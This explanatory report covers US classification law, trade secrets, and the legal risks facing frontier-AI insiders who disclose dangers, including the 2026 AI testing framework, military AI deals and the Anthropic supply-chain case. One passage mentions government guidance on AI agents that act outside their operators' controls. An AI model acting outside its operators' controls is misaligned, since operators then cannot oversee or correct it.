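# Classified frontier AI work and the legal exposure of insiders who disclose it

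## What makes information classified, and how does that differ from a company secret?

Classified information is information that an authorized US official has marked for protection under an executive order because its release could damage national security. A company secret is information that a business keeps to itself, usually because rivals would profit from it. People who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, handle company secrets every day, such as training methods, test results, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it). Some also handle classified information, and the same fact can be both kinds of secret. The difference matters to an AI insider (an employee, former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of a developer's work) who wants to reveal a danger or wrongdoing,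 because a company can normally dismiss and sue her, while the government can also prosecute her.

### The executive order

In the United States, the rules on classification come almost entirely from the President. President Obama signed the current ones, Executive Order 13526, on December 29, 2009 (the text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). The order appears still to be in force in December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) names the order as the governing text and says that reform talks under the National Security Council produced no new policy in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) still describes a system that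 runs almost exclusively on executive order, and urges Congress to write the rules itself.

Congress has so far legislated on only parts of the classification system. The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear weapons secrets separately, as Restricted Data. Section 3161 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), requires the President to set binding procedures for access to classified information. A President can therefore change most of the rules described here by signing a new order.

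### The four conditions

Under section 1.1 of the order, information may become classified only if all of the following hold:

1. The person who classifies it is an "original classification authority", an official with written power to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

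The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates can classify information, and they can delegate that power in writing to other government officials, but not to company executives. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 delegations at 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024. If a contractor produces information that seems to need classifying, section 1.3(e) requires the contractor to protect it as the order specifies and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A researcher on a government contract may therefore have to guard a result that no official has yet classified.

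For private AI laboratories, the condition about ownership and control matters most. A report that a company writes for the Pentagon under contract meets it, but a model that the company trains with its own money for its own customers does not obviously meet it. Cases between these two depend on the meaning of "control", which the order's list of definitions does not include.

The requirement that information fall under a listed subject is much easier to meet. The list includes weapons systems, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that is good at finding software flaws, or that helps its user design a pathogen, could fall under several of these. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation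 to national security. That rule probably protects much academic work on machine learning but little of the work on a model's offensive skills.

"Damage" means harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. The four conditions don't require the official to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing, so a fact can meet all four even if the public badly needs to know it.

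The 2009 executive order bars officials from classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to, or in order to conceal violations of law. But the order creates no right enforceable in court. Someone with lawful access who thinks a classification is improper can challenge it inside the agency under section 1.8. The agency must protect them from retribution, offer an impartial review and tell them that they can appeal to an interagency panel. This procedure addresses whether the information should be classified, but does not oblige anyone to act on the danger it reveals.

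### Three levels, and how classification spreads

Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", but an official with significant doubt about which level applies must choose the lower one. The Information Security Oversight Office has recommended abolishing the Confidential level, partly because many close allies use only two levels.

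Original classification is the initial decision that a fact needs protection. Most classified documents result from derivative classification, which requires no original classification authority. People classify derivatively when they copy, summarize or paraphrase classified material, whose markings they must carry over to the new document. They also do so when they follow a classification guide, in which an agency sets out which facts are secret and at what level. A company engineer who writes a memo about a classified test, for example, is classifying derivatively. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, or more than 800 derivative for each original. No later government-wide count exists because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

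The Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the figure does not mean that a third of the documents were classified unnecessarily. More worryingly, inspectors found eight of nine classification guides deficient in some respect, and three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes an October 2026 memorandum in which the Deputy Secretary of War blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications.

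An AI insider could easily overlook two further rules. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts, such as a summary, if the combination reveals something new that meets the conditions for classification. A leaked fact also stays classified, even if it has been widely published, until an authorized official releases it or its classification term ends. The term is usually ten years, but officials can set one of up to 25.

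### Who may see it

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible to receive classified information. Before getting access, the person must also have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, normally Standard Form 312 (SF-312), and must have a "need-to-know," which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that she requires the specific information for a lawful and authorized governmental function.

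A Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to see every Top Secret document, however senior the holder is. At a cleared contractor, a company that the government has approved to handle classified information, a junior engineer may therefore have access to a project that the chief executive, the head of safety and the board cannot lawfully learn anything about.

Special access programs restrict access further. Ordinarily, only a few officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. The number of people with access must be reasonably small. In extraordinarily sensitive cases, an agency head can limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to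 its director alone. An insider who sees something wrong in such a program may therefore tell very few of the people around her.

Under the order, employees and contractors who disclose classified information to unauthorized persons, even through negligence, can face sanctions including suspension without pay, removal and loss of access. Prison sentences come from statutes, which have their own definitions of what is secret.

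### What makes a company secret

A company can protect its secrets through contracts and trade-secret law, without the authorized official, listed subject or prospect of harm to the nation that classification requires. Staff usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it can cover nearly anything the company treats as confidential. Trade-secret law can also apply to people who signed no agreement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights easily fit this definition. An embarrassing test result fits less well, because the company would have to show that keeping it secret has economic value, though the employee's contract may cover it anyway.

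An employee who discloses a company secret can normally expect to be fired, sued, or both. The company may ask a court for damages and an order against further disclosure. Theft of trade secrets can also be a federal crime, but for ordinary commercial theft, prosecutors must prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. A person who only wants to warn the public rarely has that intent.

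A company can publish its own secrets whenever it likes, but it cannot release classified information, even if its own staff wrote it. A trade secret normally loses that status once it becomes generally known. The owner of a trade secret must also persuade a court that the information qualifies, whereas the executive branch decides for itself what to classify.

Controlled unclassified information falls between classified information and company secrets. It is unclassified information that the government, or a company acting for it, creates or possesses and must safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Proprietary business information in an agency's files can qualify. The marking does not make a document classified, so an insider who sees it cannot assume that the rules on clearances apply.

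### Three acts under one word

People use "whistleblowing" to mean reporting inside an organization, reporting to an official legally authorized to receive the report, or telling the press or the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts whistleblower protections among the key instruments for increasing transparency about frontier AI. That is reasonable, but a statute can protect a report to a regulator that the public never sees.

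When the information is only a company secret, an employee who takes a concern to her manager, a safety team or the board does not normally breach confidentiality, because the company already owns the information, but she does risk retaliation.

Reporting to an authorized official takes the information outside the company but keeps it confidential. The official might be a regulator or an inspector general, who receives complaints about a US agency and investigates it from within. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is immune from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The requirement of a suspected violation matters for AI because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law.

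An employee takes the greatest legal risk when she discloses information to the press or the public. Doing so usually breaches her contract, and the laws that forbid retaliation usually cover only reports to the recipients they list.

### Example: a failed safety test

A researcher at an AI company tests whether an unreleased model can break into a computer network without human help. The company has publicly promised not to release a model that can. The model succeeds, and her managers schedule the release anyway.

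If the government has no part in the test, she can take the result to the head of safety or the board without breaching confidentiality. If she suspects that the company's promise has become an unlawful deception, she can report it in confidence to a state attorney general, and the trade-secret immunity should cover her. If she goes to a newspaper, the company can dismiss her and probably sue her for breach of contract. Its case would be much stronger if she handed over the model weights than if she only described the result, and she is unlikely to be prosecuted for only describing it.

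A government agency could now plausibly run the same test. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the public will not learn the results and developers without clearances may not either.

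Suppose also that an authorized official classifies the result as Secret. All four conditions plausibly hold: the official has the authority to classify, the government produced the information, the capabilities of systems are a listed subject, and an adversary could learn from the result which attacks the model makes possible. The researcher has a clearance and a need-to-know, and the agency tells her what it found.

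Her manager has no clearance, so telling him is an unauthorized disclosure, as is telling any board member who lacks access. She can no longer take the result to the state attorney general or her own lawyer unless they have authorized access, because the trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosing classified information. She may still report it to officials whom the law authorizes to receive it. If she tells a newspaper, she risks prosecution as well as her job, even if the article contains only the sentence that would earlier have led to a dismissal and a lawsuit. The government can also end her work on the project without a trial by withdrawing her access.

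Her position is hardest if the company had run its own test first. On an ordinary reading of section 1.1, the company's result does not become classified just because an agency later gets the same one. But she now knows both results, and if she speaks about the company's test, an official may argue that she has confirmed the government's result. For a colleague who saw only the company's test and has signed nothing with the government, the result is still a company secret.

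## How much frontier AI work is already secret?

As of December 2026, most frontier AI work in the United States appears to be unclassified. Companies train their models with their own money and protect them as company secrets. The publicly known classified work is mainly government testing of models' hacking skills against secret benchmarks and military use of commercial models on classified networks. There may be more, because the existence of some classified programs is itself secret. The government also withholds some unclassified material from the public, including the rules under which companies show it new models before release.

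### The June 2026 order

Section 3 of the White House order of June 2, 2026, gave the agencies 60 days to develop the classified benchmarking process described above and to design a voluntary framework for AI developers.

The agencies use the benchmarks to set a threshold of cyber capability, and a model above it can become a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether it does after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science and technology adviser. The order does not make a covered model classified.

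Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners," and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, not at public release, as press reports often say. Officials may therefore be the first people outside the company to learn that a model is dangerous.

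The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements, including ones on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Insider risk usually means the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak, steal or sabotage. The order doesn't define the term or specify who must meet the requirements. Since they are conditions on the government's access, they most naturally apply to the officials who handle a company's model. But a nondisclosure term could also stop a company's staff from describing the government's tests, depending on the framework or the agreements signed under it.

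Section 3 also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company can refuse to take part and release its model anyway. This clause limits only Section 3 of the order and does not affect any power the government has under other laws to impose secrecy.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its AI framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so some of their employees have probably read rules that outside researchers have not.

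The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. The group's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

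Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption and manipulation of AI. The allegations are hard to test while the text is secret. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith." The White House appears not to have published the framework since.

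The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. The case is much weaker for a description of the procedure, which officials have not classified. An employee who leaked the framework would not be disclosing classified information, if Constantin's account is right, but she might still be breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

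The public is also learning less from the government's civilian testers. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which assesses the safety of new models on a budget of $10 million a year, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money.

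CAISSI still publishes some guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that it and two security agencies released in October for handling AI agents that act outside their operators' controls. One is to notify the government. Although the guidance on how companies should respond is public, the public may never learn that an incident happened.

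### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, a few days after ordering agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

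The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, so the deadline falls in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It is also expected to review how companies and agencies report AI breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. That review might create a new place for insiders to report a danger.

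On December 3, members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. The auditors will also become AI insiders, though it is unclear how much classified work they will see.

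The President's announcement does not give the Force the power to classify private research or license models. But Clayton can already classify information as head of an intelligence agency, and he now leads policy coordination for an industry that mostly works outside the classified system.

### Models on classified networks

The military's use of commercial models is the largest known area of classified frontier AI work. On May 1, 2026, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use." The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security grades for computer systems. Level 6 handles information classified up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech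 firms to deploy AI* (2026).

A company that has signed an agreement may not yet have a model running on a classified network. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The department did not disclose what it was paying each company.

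These deals grew out of earlier ones. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). More details became public only because the news site The Intercept sued for the contract records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and the four developers. The records also show that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that seldom declines a request (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

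The terms of use vary, and the public knows them mostly from company statements and press reports. OpenAI said in March that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons. CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* cites a report by the technology site The Information that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose." Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive in a letter to refuse classified work, arguing that its secrecy could allow harmful uses without their knowledge. Most of them would indeed be unable to check for such uses, though the letter is not evidence that any have occurred.

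The military can run a copy of a commercial model on a secret network without the model itself becoming classified, though officers' prompts, the model's outputs and the missions it supports may well be classified. If an agency trains the model further on classified data, the new weights are probably classified too, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data. The researchers who built the original may never learn what the government did with its copy.

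### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict over military use became public because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic's Claude models were already in use on classified military systems and reportedly played a part in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Al Jazeera.

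In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon keep the company's products out of its contracts. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the government had never done this to an American firm before. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Anthropic won in California on August 27. The judge found that the first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system and does not support the designation. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

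On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person," so the majority did not require hostile intent. It held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent. Unlike the California judge, the majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy.

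Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing. The court appears not to have decided by December. Meanwhile, the department can exclude Claude from its contracts, although a contractor may still be able to use Claude in unrelated business.

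The case concerns a company's refusal, not an individual's disclosure. But the public learned of the disagreement largely because Anthropic's leaders fought it openly, which the company says cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An employee who objects to the same terms at a company that quietly accepts them has no public dispute to cite.

### Plans for more classified work

The government also plans to bring more AI work inside its own secure facilities. Three days after the June 2 order, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military and the intelligence agencies. It set a 90-day deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" and for a plan that should include high-security computing facilities for advanced AI. Agencies may customize commercial models or develop their own where commercial ones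 are unsuitable.

The memorandum directs agencies to offer willing developers help with protecting their technology, including "personnel vetting," so the government could become involved in checking staff who have never worked on a government contract. Officials must also start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts to help with national security problems. Its members might need clearances while keeping their private-sector jobs.

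The memorandum also gives companies a reason to avoid open conflict. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the government from using an AI system that government personnel depend on.

The Energy Department is involved in these plans through the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to scientific research. The memorandum directs the department to use the program to develop national security applications, including with private companies. In August the department's Office of Science also signed an agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency, on AI work under the program. Much of this research may be open, but the department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so company staff on some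 projects could encounter Restricted Data. None of these plans amounts to the nationalization of AI laboratories that some writers have proposed.

### What company staff now handle

Staff at the frontier AI companies fall roughly into three groups, according to the most sensitive government material they handle.

| Government work | What staff handle | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Company secrets only | Researchers training a commercial model; most product and office staff |
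| Confidential but unclassified | Contract terms, the unpublished framework, arrangements for government access to unreleased models | Lawyers and policy staff who reviewed the draft framework; engineers who set up that access |
| Classified | Secret test results, military data and uses, models adapted to them | Cleared engineers who support models on classified networks; staff who receive classified benchmark results |

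Staff who do no government work are probably by far the largest group. It is unclear how many employees do classified work. Even a company's total number of cleared employees would be a poor estimate, because cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon employed cleared staff for other government work long before the current AI agreements.

People can also move between the groups without changing jobs. An engineer who sets up government access to an unreleased model starts doing classified work as soon as an agency gives her its secret test results. The duty of secrecy continues after classified work ends. Anthropic employees who supported Claude on classified systems must still protect what they learned there, even though the Pentagon has excluded the company from its contracts.

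## Can the government classify work that a private laboratory does on its own?

Under current law, the government usually cannot classify research that a company does with its own money and for its own purposes. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has someone produce for it. The government can bring private work under the order by contracting for it or buying it. It can also put a secrecy order on a patent application, and the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it. Broader secrecy for AI research would probably require a new statute, and the First Amendment might not allow one.

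### Classified contracts

Companies normally come under classification rules by agreement. An agency that awards a classified contract gives the company a specification listing which parts of the work are classified. The industrial security rules (32 CFR Part 117) then bind the company. Neither the company nor its staff may access classified information until the government has found the company itself eligible.

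A classified contract does not make the company's other work classified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* repeats the executive order's limit on ownership and control for information that a contractor originates outside such a contract. It also lists a condition that the information incorporate classified material the contractor already had access to, but does not make clear whether this condition always applies.

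An employee's prior access to classified information is probably the most likely way for it to end up in a commercial product. Suppose an engineer learns from a classified test which cyberattacks a model makes possible, then writes a filter for the public version that blocks exactly those attacks. The filter's documentation may now contain classified information, even though the government did not pay for the filter. If the company suspects this, it must guard the material until the interested agency decides whether it is classified.

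A company with no government work has no such duty. The Code of Federal Regulations also contains NASA's rule on private proposals. If NASA declines to fund a proposal but thinks it would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction," it should normally tell the company why. NASA also instructs the company to protect the proposal until another agency gives an advisory opinion. The wording suggests NASA doesn't believe it can classify the proposal itself.

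### Ownership, control and emergency powers

The government could buy a model or a body of research, and it would then own the information. The meaning of "control" is less clear. President Clinton's 1995 order on classification, which the current one replaced, defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, a company's own results would stay outside the classification system, because no agency originated them. The current order does not define the term, so officials could argue for a wider meaning.

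The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to perform them before other work. He can also demand information about industrial capacity. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

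The Act does not give the government a general power to classify what a company knows. An agency that receives a company's test results can classify its own analysis of them, but it would need a further argument to classify the company's copy. The government would have a stronger case under a compulsory contract, because the company would then be producing the work for the government. No one has yet tested whether the Act can force a laboratory to build a new model, or to accept secrecy terms that its staff must also accept.

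In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court limited what a President can do without Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

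A President who took over an AI laboratory or declared its research secret by order alone would face the same problem. Congress has passed laws that restrict private nuclear information and private patent applications, and a court could infer that Congress meant to leave other private research unrestricted.

The government's best reply is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the President's authority to protect national security information to the Constitution. But in that case the government had denied a Navy worker a security clearance, and so access to secrets it already held. The case is weak support for a power over information the government never had.

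### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. Nestor (2026) describes the process in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends the ones that match to a defense agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. The order delays the patent and bars the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it. The government must renew the order every year in peacetime.

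The current list of subjects is classified. A 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats, so an inventor may not know that her application is at risk. She can petition the office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but she may not know which fact caused the concern. She can also claim compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real."

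Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, which is less reliable than an official count.

Most of these orders cover inventions made by the government or under its contracts. The office calls orders on private inventions "John Doe" orders. It issued 76 of them from fiscal 2020 through 2023 and none in fiscal 2024. According to the video transcript, it issued 18 in fiscal 2025.

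An AI company can avoid secrecy orders by not applying for a patent. Often it wouldn't apply anyway, since a patent requires it to explain the invention to its rivals, and model weights and safety test results are poor candidates for patents. Nestor also points out that US patent law lets an inventor disclose an invention publicly and still file for a patent within a set time. The information may therefore be public before an order arrives. Secrecy orders are a risk for a company that tries to patent a new chip design or training method, but they are a weak way to make a laboratory's research secret.

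### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest. It defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The information is "born secret," meaning it has this status from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision. A history of nuclear classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

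The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information* applies even to people who might generate such information. The Energy Department has rarely used the Atomic Energy Act to classify private technology, though. The one well-known case dates from June 2001, when the department classified information about a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed.

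AI models make the doctrine relevant to people who have never worked on nuclear technology. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it only combined public sources. They think the weights, or at least the relevant part of them, might also be born secret if a company publishes them and anyone can use them to retrieve weapons information. If the company keeps the weights private and can block such answers, perhaps only the outputs would be. No court appears to have ruled on either point, and it is unclear how anyone would separate the "nuclear" weights from the rest.

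A safety evaluation could also contain Restricted Data. Testing whether a model reveals weapons information requires questions about weapons and someone who knows the right answers. The model's answer might be a guess, but an expert's note that it is correct confirms a secret, which is one reason to run the tests in government facilities. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described early tests of this kind on Anthropic's models and reported that President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings.

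An employee without access to nuclear secrets usually cannot tell whether a model's alarming answer about nuclear weapons is accurate. If she attaches the transcript to a complaint, she may be passing on Restricted Data without knowing it. A general statement that the model failed a nuclear safety test is much less likely to contain any. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a model's ability to design a pathogen or attack a computer network, so most of the dangers that AI companies test for fall outside it.

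### The Progressive case

The government's best-known attempt to enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and government employees and worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that secrecy was hindering public debate about nuclear weapons.

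The government sued to stop the article's publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Attorney General seek a court order against anyone about to break its rules on Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government conceded the information was publicly available but argued that the article presented concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another."

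Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 1979. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let an ordinary reader build one, since that takes enormous resources. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate about nuclear policy. He thought a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but he preferred that risk because a later court could correct the error, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war.

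Warren also explained why he was departing from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He gave two main reasons. First, the Pentagon Papers were historical, and the government had not shown that publishing them would do grave harm. Second, no statute had authorized an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorized injunctions.

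The magazine appealed, and the appeals court in Chicago heard arguments in September. A few days later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect. The appeals court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the injunction had been lawful, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

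Warren's ruling is therefore a trial court's preliminary decision, which other courts don't have to follow. It shows that a judge can stop publication when the feared harm is catastrophic and a specific statute applies. But it is a poor guide to how today's Supreme Court would treat the born-secret rule, let alone a rule for AI. Zhang and Henderson also see a warning for AI companies in the ruling. After finding the article potentially harmful, Warren seemed to assume that its publisher had reason to believe it would injure the United States. A company that has publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks might find it hard to deny the same knowledge.

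### Would a new statute survive the First Amendment?

Congress could pass a law that treats some AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons data, but it appears not to have done so as of December 2026. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports classifying dangerous AI research but argues that an agency would need new legislation first. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, and no existing statute gives any agency this power over AI.

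The main constitutional objection to a law classifying private research is that it would be a prior restraint, which stops speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect a court to uphold the classification of research only if the government shows that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think academic research would be strongly protected, and that commercial research would also be protected, though possibly less.

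Nestor notes that in the Pentagon Papers case, the government could not stop the publication of classified documents that its own officials had written. She suggests that it should have even less power over an idea that a private person had without its help. She also criticizes the lack of notice when the list of sensitive subjects is secret. An AI law with a classified list of forbidden topics would have the same defect, and researchers might avoid lawful subjects for fear of breaking a rule they could not read.

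The government has some good replies. The Supreme Court has long accepted that some secrets, such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime, justify a prior restraint. Nestor concedes that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify one, so the Invention Secrecy Act could be constitutional in general even if an order against a particular inventor is not. Congress could also make an AI law easier to defend in court by defining the forbidden information narrowly and giving the researcher a quick hearing before a judge.

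Another reply is that some of what a laboratory produces may not be speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, and a federal trial court agreed that his code was speech. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Mark and Scher infer from the litigation that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That distinction makes sense because people can read an algorithm to understand an idea, but they mostly use weights to run a machine. A ban on publishing weights would then be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the research behind them.

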